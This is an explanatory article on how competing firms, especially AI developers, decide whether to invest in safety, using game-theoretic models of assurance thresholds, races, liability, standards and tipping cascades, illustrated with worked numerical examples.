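# When firms keep paying for safety: conditional cooperation and assurance thresholds under competition

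## What is an assurance threshold?

A firm's assurance threshold is the least assurance about its rivals' safety investment that makes investing in safety its own best choice. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a firm developing a hazardous technology gives up to lower the risk of harm. The firm gives up time by developing more slowly or releasing later. A firm that withholds safety investment to save resources or move faster is skimping. Rivals that skimp may overtake a firm that invests, so how much a firm is willing to give up can depend on what it expects its rivals to do. The concept of an assurance threshold belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much recent work on it concerns the companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

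The heads of two such companies discussed this problem in a joint session at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that a slightly slower pace would help society get the arrival of human-level AI right, but said this would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

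On another panel that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, and whether he would then advocate a pause. "I think so," he replied, according to the newsletter passage reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, open their model of a dangerous technology race with these remarks, which they read as a wish to slow down only if rivals do the same. (They also credit Amodei with saying that more time would be "better for the world", as does their source, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In the Forum's transcript and in the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), the speaker is Hassabis.)

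### A game between two firms

Suppose two competing firms must each choose to invest in safety or skimp on it, without knowing the other's choice. Each firm then faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment).

| | Rival invests | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests** | R | S |
| **Firm skimps** | T | P |

A higher number means the firm prefers that outcome after considering everything it cares about, including profit, reputation and its own exposure to a disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed AI companies with a matrix of this form. They note that the matrix is a simplification, because real investment in safety comes in degrees, a firm may skimp without meaning to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

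A firm's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given its rival's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. A game may have several equilibria. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and an observer can't predict from the payoffs alone which shop it will be.

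A firm's best replies depend only on how R compares with T when the rival invests and how S compares with P when the rival skimps. The order of the four payoffs determines which game the firms are playing.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply if rival invests | Best reply if rival skimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Skimp | Skimp |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T, P > S and R > P | Invest | Skimp |
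| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Skimp | Invest |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Invest | Invest |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Skimp | Skimp |

In a prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual skimping, although both firms would be better off if both invested. The assurance game has two equilibria, mutual investment and mutual skimping, and both firms prefer mutual investment. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In chicken, mutual skimping is so bad that a firm will pay for safety if its rival won't, but it would much rather the rival paid. It has two equilibria (leaving aside those in which firms choose at random), each with one firm investing and the other free-riding.

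Deadlock resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that skimping is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. In deadlock, however, the firms also prefer mutual skimping to mutual investment, so they gain nothing by cooperating. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in any single round, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over a whole race, though, unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, mutual safety is worth more, and the race as a whole becomes a social dilemma.

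A conditional cooperator invests in safety if it sees or expects enough others to invest, and otherwise skimps. It may do this out of fairness or public spirit, as people often assume, but an entirely selfish firm would behave the same way in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a selfish firm has no reason to cooperate conditionally, though it can have one if it might face the same rival again.

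### How sure a firm has to be

Let q be the probability, in the firm's own estimation, that its rival will invest. If the firm invests, its expected payoff is qR + (1 − q)S. If it skimps, its expected payoff is qT + (1 − q)P. Investing is therefore the better choice when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

On the left is the firm's gain from investing alongside a rival that invests, multiplied by the chance of having such a rival. On the right is its loss from investing while the rival skimps, multiplied by the chance of that. In an assurance game R − T and P − S are both positive, and solving for q gives the belief threshold, which is the assurance threshold stated as a probability:

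q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The firm should invest when q is above q* and skimp when q is below it. Askell and colleagues start from the same expected-value condition and speak of "minimum trust thresholds". They list five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a better result from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a lone cooperator, a smaller gain for a lone defector, and a worse result from mutual defection. More trust raises q, while each of the other four lowers q* by changing one of the payoffs.

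If R = 10, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 1, a firm gains 3 by investing when its rival invests and loses 4 by investing when its rival skimps, so q* = 4/7, or about 0.57. A firm that sees a 50% chance of its rival investing will skimp, since it expects 6 from skimping and 5.5 from investing. Game theorists call the best choice at these even odds risk dominant. Here that choice is skimping, even though each firm would earn twice as much if both invested as it would if both skimped.

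If S rises from 1 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, the loss from investing alone falls to 2 and q* falls to 2/5, or 0.4. S might rise because some customers stay with the careful firm even when its rival gets to market first. Investing becomes risk dominant, with an expected payoff of 6.5 against 6 for not investing when the rival is equally likely to do either. Both equilibria remain and the payoff from mutual investment is unchanged, but a firm needs less confidence that its rival will invest before it is willing to invest itself.

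The formula also shows that a bigger reward for cooperating doesn't always lower the threshold. If R rises from 10 to 20 while T rises from 7 to 17, q* stays the same, because the payoff from skimping alone has grown by the same amount as the payoff from investing together.

The rival is doing the same calculation, so its willingness to invest depends on what it expects the firm to do, which depends in turn on what the firm expects of it. With S = 1, two firms that each see a one-half chance of the other investing will both skimp, and each will then have good evidence that its doubts were justified. This is why Askell and colleagues describe trust as subject to virtuous and vicious cycles. But they note that in games like chicken, more trust makes a firm less willing to cooperate. In chicken both differences in the formula are negative, so the inequality reverses and the firm invests only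 if q is *below* the critical value.

### Where the threshold exists, and in what units

The belief threshold q* lies between 0 and 1 only while R exceeds T and P exceeds S. As S rises towards P (5 in the example above), q* falls to zero. Beyond that point the game becomes harmony, and the firm invests whatever its rival does. As T rises towards R (10 in the example), q* rises to one, and beyond that point the firm skimps whatever its rival does. Assurance about rivals can change a firm's conduct only between these limits. Much of what moves a firm across them, such as liability law, customers' demands and the firm's own exposure to disaster, has little to do with its opinion of its rivals.

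Two firms in the same market can be in different zones, and the threshold can be expressed in units other than probability. For a firm with many rivals, the participation threshold is the number or share of them that must invest before it will. The threshold can also be defined without reference to beliefs, as how dangerous the technology must be before restraint makes sense.

Roussel and colleagues ask this about two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. They vary how bad losing control of it would be relative to the value of winning safely, and work out two critical levels for each state. Above the lower level, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses. Above the higher level, it is the best reply even to a rival that races. If both states are below both levels, the only equilibrium is a race, which the paper calls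 Preemption. If both are above both levels, each pauses whatever the other does, which it calls Safe Harmony. If both are between the levels, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last, which it calls Trust. If the states differ, a leader that expects to win anyway may pause while a laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake, and more trust would not make the laggard pause.

The same pattern appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that choose between racing at full speed and pacing, which means holding capability to the rate at which safety advances. Pacing is an equilibrium if the risk of disaster is above one cutoff, and racing is an equilibrium if the risk is below a higher cutoff, so both are equilibria between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh find only two of the three zones. At low risk, a firm in their model keeps developing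 whatever its rival does, and at high risk it stops if and only if its rival stops. No firm stops unconditionally. This makes sense because they assume that the leading firm's technology alone determines the danger, so a firm that stops while its rival continues gives up profit and remains just as exposed.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Journalists tend to describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, but what they report also fits a stag hunt. Transformer used the phrase of the executives at Davos, and Axios used it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a report on a 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international framework to slow development and said that no company could do so alone. The inability to slow down alone shows only that P is greater than S, and the wish that everyone would slow down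 together shows only that R is greater than P. Both inequalities hold in either game. Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't settle which game the firms are in, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody.

The two games differ in whether a company whose rivals really have slowed down does better to slow down with them (R) or to take the lead (T). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the coming decade of AI was read in US policy circles, thought that a few months' advantage might be permanent and that the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too great, which amounts to claiming that T exceeds R. Roussel and colleagues describe the opposite view, crediting Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with recasting the race as a "trust dilemma" on the ground that racing raises the danger of war and of losing control of AI. The answer may also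 depend on which decision companies face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate the argument with numbers. They first represent the view of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They then lower P to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and T to 3 because the winner may never get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With T equal to R, racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so q* is exactly 1. An actor would have to be certain of its rival's restraint before restraint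 was even as good as racing. They ask readers to attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order, and a slight further fall in T would create a real assurance game. If T fell to 2.5, q* would be about 0.67.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building AI alone with mutual restraint based on the probability of doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone wins unless doom occurs, so building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of doom multiplied by its harm exceeds the chance of a safe win multiplied by its value. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the essay answers, had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, but with these payoffs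 the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

Ash's main worry was what happens to the side that loses. The essay argues that this cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because R and T don't depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, but S and P do depend on it, and so does the threshold. If the chance of doom is 20% and defeat is exactly as bad as victory is good, the essay's payoffs give a q* of about 0.44. If defeat is three times as bad, q* rises to about 0.62. The game is still a stag hunt, but a side that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back would now race.

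## When does safety pay whatever rivals do?

A firm invests in safety whatever its rivals do if the benefits it keeps for itself cover the cost even when they skimp. Askell and colleagues, drawing on the economics of product safety, list several such benefits. Customers will pay more for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer. A firm with fewer accidents protects its reputation, faces fewer lawsuits and gives regulators less reason to burden it with new rules. It may also recruit and keep staff more easily, since employees at technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build.

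The firm must weigh this against the cost of data, testing and research, and any revenue it loses by limiting a product or not building it. A self-driving car with a low speed limit, for example, is safer but harder to sell. Delay can cost more than all of these if the first firm to market can lock in customers and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. But Askell and colleagues concede that being first is often no advantage. Firms that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and a careful firm then loses little by being slow.

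These private returns are strongest for faults that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes how users' complaints about untrustworthy AI models push companies to fix them, sometimes within days, and how one company's fix puts pressure on the others. Customers put much less pressure on companies over dangers that are rare or hard to see. As Askell and colleagues point out, passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and most buyers of AI are in the same position. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of bystanders.

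### Two airlines and a suitcase

Some of a firm's risk may come from its rivals, which changes what its own safety investment is worth. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags when unscreened bags could still reach its planes from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 arrived this way. It started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, neither of which inspected it.

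In the two-firm version of the model, each airline can pay a cost c to screen its own bags. Screening reduces the probability that those bags cause an accident from p to zero. An airline that doesn't screen also has a probability q of sending its rival a bomb, which the rival's screening can't stop. (Here q is a chance of harm, not a firm's belief about its rival.) An accident costs L, and a second accident adds nothing. Each airline's expected costs are then as follows.

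| | Rival invests | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests** | c | c + qL |
| **Firm skimps** | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

If the rival invests, the firm should invest when c is below pL, the expected loss that screening removes. If the rival skimps, the firm should invest when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

c < p(1 − q)L.

This cutoff is lower because, with probability q, a bomb from the rival will cause the loss anyway, and the firm's own screening will be wasted. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an isolated airline can buy complete freedom from risk, which an airline with a careless rival cannot do.

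If p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, the cutoffs are 80 and 100. The game the firms are in depends on whether safety costs less than 80, between 80 and 100, or more than 100.

| Cost of safety | Game | What each firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Harmony | Invests whatever the rival does |
| 80 to 100 | Assurance game | Invests if the rival invests |
| 100 to 280 | Prisoner's dilemma | Skimps, though both would gain if both invested |
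| Above 280 | Deadlock | Skimps, and both prefer this |

When safety costs 90, each firm loses 90 if both invest and 280 if neither does. Yet investing leaves a firm only 10 better off if its rival also invests, and 10 worse off if the rival doesn't, so it pays only if the firm believes the probability that its rival will invest is above 0.5. In general, this belief threshold is (c − p(1 − q)L) / pqL, which gives 0.25 at a cost of 85 and 0.75 at a cost of 95.

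In this example, the assurance game arises over a narrow band of costs, and the prisoner's dilemma over a band nine times as wide. The assurance band is pqL wide, a fraction q of the upper cutoff. If the chance of harm from a rival were 1% instead of 20%, only a firm whose safety costs came within 1% of pL would base its decision on what its rival did. The band also depends on the assumption that a second accident adds no further loss. If losses added up, both cutoffs would equal pL, and the rival's conduct would not affect the firm's decision, however much damage it did. Shared danger therefore makes firms' safety investments depend on each other less than one might expect.

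Firms with different costs may also settle on different choices. If screening costs one airline 70 and the other 120, the first will invest and the second won't, and neither needs to know anything about the other. When there are many firms, a few that invest may lead the rest to do the same.

### Losing customers to a careless rival

Kunreuther and Heal leave competition for customers out of their payoffs. To add it, let m be the profit that a careful firm loses when its rival skimps on safety and undercuts it or gets to market first, and let g be the profit that the careless firm gains. The two cutoffs become p(1 − q)L − m and pL − g, so the band between them is pqL + m − g wide.

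If m = 30 and g = 0, the cutoffs in the example are 50 and 100. A firm with a cost of 60, which would have invested whatever its rival did, now needs a little assurance, with a belief threshold of 0.2. At a cost of 90, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

If the careless firm instead gains everything the careful one loses, with m and g both equal to 30, the cutoffs are 50 and 70. The band is no wider than before, and a firm with a cost of 90, which was inside it, now faces a prisoner's dilemma. Lost market share widens the band only if it hurts the careful firm more than it helps the careless one. That could happen because the careless firm has to cut its price to win the customers, or because the careful firm is close to failing and losing them could put it out of business.

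### Races for a single prize

In a race to build a decisive technology, the winner may gain nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first widely used model of such a race for AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that destroys everything the teams value. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

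Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth se. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en),

or, if μ is at least en, when every team chooses full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to one half, two teams choose full safety. More knowledge makes matters worse in this example. If both teams know each other's capabilities at full enmity, the risk rises to about 67%, because a leader with a small lead takes risks to protect it.

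Enmity depends partly on how the prize is divided. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. If the teams value those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the two-team example, that is enough to raise safety from one half to full. The proposed pledge binds only if every competitor signs it, so no team risks being the only one bound to share its winnings.

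*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms' choice of how to spend a budget rather than their choice of capability. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, the firms shift resources towards speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that staying out gives a firm no protection from a catastrophe, which is also why firms don't stop alone in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

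When each firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk changes sign at the critical size. With few firms, extra computing power or money can make AGI safer because some of it goes to safety, which is why Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them. A cap on computing power could be a mistake in such a market. This result comes from treating speed and safety as competing uses of one budget. It would matter less if the main obstacle to safety were time, because a larger budget can't give a firm more time once a competitor has finished.

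Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, draws a similar conclusion about states, using a model of the race between the United States and China in which faster development brings a greater risk of ruin. The prospect of ruin doesn't deter either side from racing if both would suffer it no matter who caused it. Only a loss that falls on the responsible side alone can deter them.

### When competition makes firms safer

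Competition has the opposite effect where accidents fall mainly on the firm that causes them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells several competing businesses access to its model. The businesses could be travel agencies that use the model in a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes misbehaves, such as by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, and the agency pays for the damage. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by training the model on more safety data.

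Safety cuts an agency's costs, and an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The amount each spends doesn't depend on what the others spend, so no agency needs assurance about its rivals. The provider, however, may spend too little. Its work benefits every agency, but it negotiates a fee with each separately and recovers only part of the benefit. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but they have no means of doing so.

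Even here, total safety investment may fall if competition cuts the agencies' profits so much that they have less to gain from any improvement. The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI won't let one agency drive the others from the market. Tsoy therefore doesn't contradict Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A company may compete to have the most reliable chatbot while underinvesting in protection against a disaster that would also ruin its competitors.

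*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a firm's caution can be unconditional or depend on what its rival does. Two firms choose whether to release an AI system now or hold it back for a period of testing. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one incurs liability costs. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market if its rival joins. The danger is high enough that immediate release loses money on average in the first period. If testing is perfect, the firms' joint profits are highest when both wait.

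The head start may still tempt them to rush. It tempts a firm more if its rival is rushing too, because two firms that share the early market also share the early losses. Suppose that a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, that the liability for an unsafe system equals the profit from a safe one, that the firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that the firms weigh the early and later periods equally. If the first mover would keep less than about 61% of the later market, each firm waits whatever its rival does. If the first mover would keep more than about 72%, each rushes whatever its rival does. Between those levels, each waits only if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both rush in this middle range a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

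These cutoffs rest on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period with no further harm. That assumption suits ordinary products better than the worst dangers of AI. The model also covers only when firms release a system, not how much they spend on safety.

### When one firm's safety replaces another's

A rival's investment can also weaken a firm's reason to invest. Two firms' investments are complements when more investment by one makes the other want to invest more, and substitutes when it makes the other want to invest less. In Kunreuther and Heal's comparison, an airline gets more from screening if the other airline screens, but a person gets less from a vaccine if everyone else has had it, because there is nobody left to catch the disease from.

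The difference depends on which risks the investment removes. Screening removes the risk from a firm's own bags but not from its rival's. If safety investment instead protected a firm against both, then with the same numbers as before, investing would save it 280 if its rival skimped and 100 if its rival invested. A firm with a cost of 150 would then invest only if its rival skimped, as in a game of chicken.

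Safety research can be a substitute or a complement. If one company develops a safety method and publishes it, its rivals may stop paying for their own research. In Tsoy's model, the agencies reduce their own safety training by exactly as much as the provider's training is worth to them, until they do none. Total safety doesn't fall, and once the agencies have stopped spending, further work by the provider raises it. A published method may also make safety cheaper to adopt. In the airline example, a rival whose cost fell from 90 to 70 would go from investing only if others did to investing regardless of what others did. Spending on research can therefore be a substitute while the use of its results is a complement. This makes a drop in a company's safety budget weak evidence that it has become less safe.

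Waiting to release a product can also be a form of free-riding. When tests are imperfect and firms use similar technology, a firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. In the model of Choi and colleagues, one firm releases early and the other waits to learn from it if there is a 57% chance that both systems are unsafe, tests detect three unsafe systems in four, the first mover keeps 60% of the later market, and the liability and the weight of the two periods are as before. The waiting firm would release its own system if its rival held back, so its delay, though it looks cautious, doesn't show that it is a conditional cooperator.

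In the race for AGI, one firm's caution is more likely to encourage caution in its rivals than to discourage it. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. The commitment works because the others then need to spend less on speed. It would have no effect on a rival that could already win easily, and little effect on one that did not believe it.

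### Liability and minimum standards

Governments can move a firm's cutoffs by making it pay for the harm it does to others. In the airline model, Kunreuther and Heal find that a firm liable for its rival's losses as well as its own would invest whenever c was below (p + q)L, which is 300 in the example. Almost every firm that was in a prisoner's dilemma would then invest voluntarily. But the source of a loss can be hard to prove. Investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had destroyed Pan Am 103 and where it had come from. A firm also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

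Insurance could play the same part if one insurer covered both airlines. It could require both to screen and, in return, cut each premium by 100, the full expected loss that screening removes. An insurer that covered only one airline would cut its premium by only 80 if the other airline did not screen, which is less than the 90 that screening costs.

A fine for skimping raises both cutoffs by the amount of the fine. For a firm with a cost of 90, any fine above 10 makes safety worth paying for whatever its rival does. For a firm with a cost of 150, the fine would have to exceed 70. A fine of 60 would move that firm from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Weak enforcement can thus turn firms that would have skimped whatever their rivals did into conditional cooperators. These firms have no use for information about rivals' conduct until the fine is in place.

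For a single firm, Choi and colleagues derive the liability rule L = D / (1 + C), where L is the amount the firm should pay, D is the harm to society, and C is the benefit of a safe system to consumers, measured in units of the firm's profit. If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, the firm should pay a fifth of the harm. A firm that paid for all of the harm would be too cautious, because it doesn't receive all of the benefit. But the rule corrects only the incentives that firms have jointly. With two competitors, the head start may still make each of them rush, so the paper proposes weakening first-mover advantages or regulating the firms directly.

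A minimum standard applies to both firms at once. In the airline example, if investing costs between 80 and 280, both airlines are better off when the law requires both to invest. Between 80 and 100, neither would want to break the law if it trusted the other to keep it. An industry association could achieve something similar by refusing bags from airlines that don't screen. Members would then face no danger from outsiders, and their cutoff for investing would rise to 100 whatever the outsiders did. AI companies have no comparable way to protect themselves from a catastrophe that starts at a rival.

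Standards can fail if they bind the wrong firm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two firms first agree how to share the revenue, then add safety in turn. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each firm 1, and adding x units costs a firm x². Without regulation, each firm adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety and each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

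If the law requires 0.9 units in the finished product and holds only the specialist responsible, the developer adds nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist is left with 0.09, and the product is less safe than it was without the law. If the law instead requires 0.6 units from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, each firm adds 0.6 and earns a profit of 0.84. Safety and both profits are then higher than with no law, because each firm can rely on the other's contribution.

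Tsoy finds no such backfiring when a standard applies to the businesses that use a model, and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters a good deal. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge customers for the expense it saves them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the shares are already fixed when the developer decides how much safety work to do, so it gains nothing by making the specialist's duty cheaper to meet.

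## How many rivals must invest before a firm will?

When some of a firm's rivals invest in safety and others skimp, the firm's own best choice can depend on how many invest. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices of this kind, beginning with professional hockey players who wouldn't wear helmets. One player had told Newsweek that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he did so because the other players did. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

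Suppose there are ten identical firms. A firm that skimps on safety earns 20, plus 2 for each rival that invests. A firm that invests earns 9, plus 4 for each rival that invests. With five investing rivals, a firm earns 30 by skimping and 29 by investing. With six, it earns 32 by skimping and 33 by investing, so its participation threshold is six. If all ten invest, each earns 45, and if none does, each earns 20. Both outcomes are equilibria. The firms can stay at the worse one indefinitely because a firm that switches alone loses 11. Schelling notes that nobody will go first without confidence that enough others will follow.

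The size of the industry matters too. If there were only six such firms, none could have six investing rivals, so each would skimp whatever the others did. Yet each would earn 29 if all six invested and only 20 if none did, so they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling therefore describes some prisoner's dilemmas among many players as assurance games with too few players. This applies only where payoffs depend on the number of rivals that invest rather than the share, because removing firms doesn't change a threshold that is set as a share.

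### A cascade among five firms

Participation thresholds usually differ between firms. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that what a group does can depend on exactly how its members' thresholds are distributed.

The airline model shows how costs produce such thresholds. Suppose five airlines each face a 10% chance of an accident from their own unscreened bags and a 20% chance of receiving a bomb from each rival that doesn't screen. An accident costs 1,000. Screening saves an airline 100 if all four rivals screen, and each rival that doesn't screen cuts the saving by a fifth.

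| Rivals that invest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from investing | 41 | 51 | 64 | 80 | 100 |

If screening costs airline A 40, B 50, C 60, D 70 and E 90, their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 investing rivals. A invests even if no rival does. B then has one investing rival, so screening saves it 51 and costs it 50, and it invests too. C now has the two investing rivals it needs. Once C invests, D has its three, and once D invests, E has its four, so all five invest.

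If B's cost rises from 50 to 52, its threshold goes from 1 to 2. C also needs two investing rivals, so B and C each wait for the other, and A invests alone. When all five invested, each airline paid only for its own screening, at most 90. Now A's expected loss is 630, including its screening, and each of the others can expect to lose 539.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is easy to make the same mistake about an industry in which only one firm invests, because the others may be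 conditional cooperators who each need at least two rivals to invest first.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a general test for such gaps. A cascade reaches everyone only if, for each number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L members have thresholds of L or lower. The five airlines fail this test at L = 1 once B's threshold is 2, because only A has a threshold of 1 or lower. Macy and Evtushenko also ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or too late for their thresholds. A little randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to gaps, since someone would eventually act too early and prompt the rest to follow. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it is unlikely to help much in an industry with a handful of firms.

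### Which firms can tip the rest?

A group of firms tips an industry if its members' decision to invest leads all the others to invest. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with three airlines, using the same model. Screening costs two of them 85 each and the third 200. The first two each have a 10% chance of passing a bomb to each rival, and the third has a 30% chance. If no other airline screens, screening would save the first two only 63 each and the third 162, so none of them invests.

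If the government or an industry association makes the third airline screen, the saving for each of the others rises to 90, and both choose to invest. The third airline is 38 worse off while it invests alone, but once the others follow, its expected costs are 200, compared with 352 when nobody invested. The costs of the other two fall from 433 to 85, so they could afford to pay the third to go first. Persuading one of the smaller airlines instead would not lead any other airline to invest, since the other smaller airline's saving would rise only to 70, still short of its cost of 85.

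Heal and Kunreuther (2007) argue in *Social Reinforcement* that the smallest group able to tip an industry consists of the firms whose investment does most to make others want to invest. This is a good guide if the firms are about equally hard to persuade, but otherwise it can mislead. In one of their examples, ten players all have the same effect on each other, but only the most reluctant one can tip the rest.

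Something similar happens among five firms with thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Persuading the most willing firm to invest has no further effect, because the next firm needs two investing rivals. Persuading one of the most reluctant firms gives the most willing firm the one rival it needs, and the other three then follow in turn. A campaign that starts with the firms most sympathetic to safety may therefore stall where one that starts with a reluctant firm would succeed.

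The reluctant firm may also cost more to persuade. If screening cost the three airlines 80, 80 and 199, a subsidy of 37 to the third would tip the industry, but so would subsidies of 17 to each of the first two, which total 34. Kunreuther and Heal claim that the cheapest group to persuade is always the smallest one, but they prove only that the cheapest group would not tip the industry if any member were left out.

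Tipping depends on investments being complements, because with substitutes each firm that invests gives the next less reason to invest. Tipping is easier when attackers choose their targets, because they turn to the airlines that still don't screen, which gives those airlines more reason to start.

Heal and Kunreuther also point to cascades among countries. The United States paid to develop the engines and refineries for unleaded petrol, which made it easier for other countries to adopt the fuel. Germany adopted it before Italy, and sellers in parts of Italy then began offering it to German tourists before the law required them to. Here the first movers lowered the cost for those who followed, as a firm can do by publishing a safety method.

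### When one careless firm is enough

In some industries, the least careful firm determines how safe everyone is. Heal and Kunreuther describe an organisation whose staff keep important files on a shared drive. An intruder can reach the drive through any of their computers, so one careless user can undo everyone else's precautions.

Suppose a firm gains 3 by investing if all its rivals invest and loses 2 by investing if none does. With one rival, its belief threshold is 0.4. With four rivals, its decision also depends on what it gains or loses by investing when only some of them do.

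If each additional investor helps equally, the firm's payoff from investing rises in even steps from −2 to 3. The firm will invest if at least two of its four rivals do, or if it thinks each rival is more than 40% likely to invest. Two firms that invest can therefore lead the other three to do the same. The 40% threshold is the same for any number of rivals.

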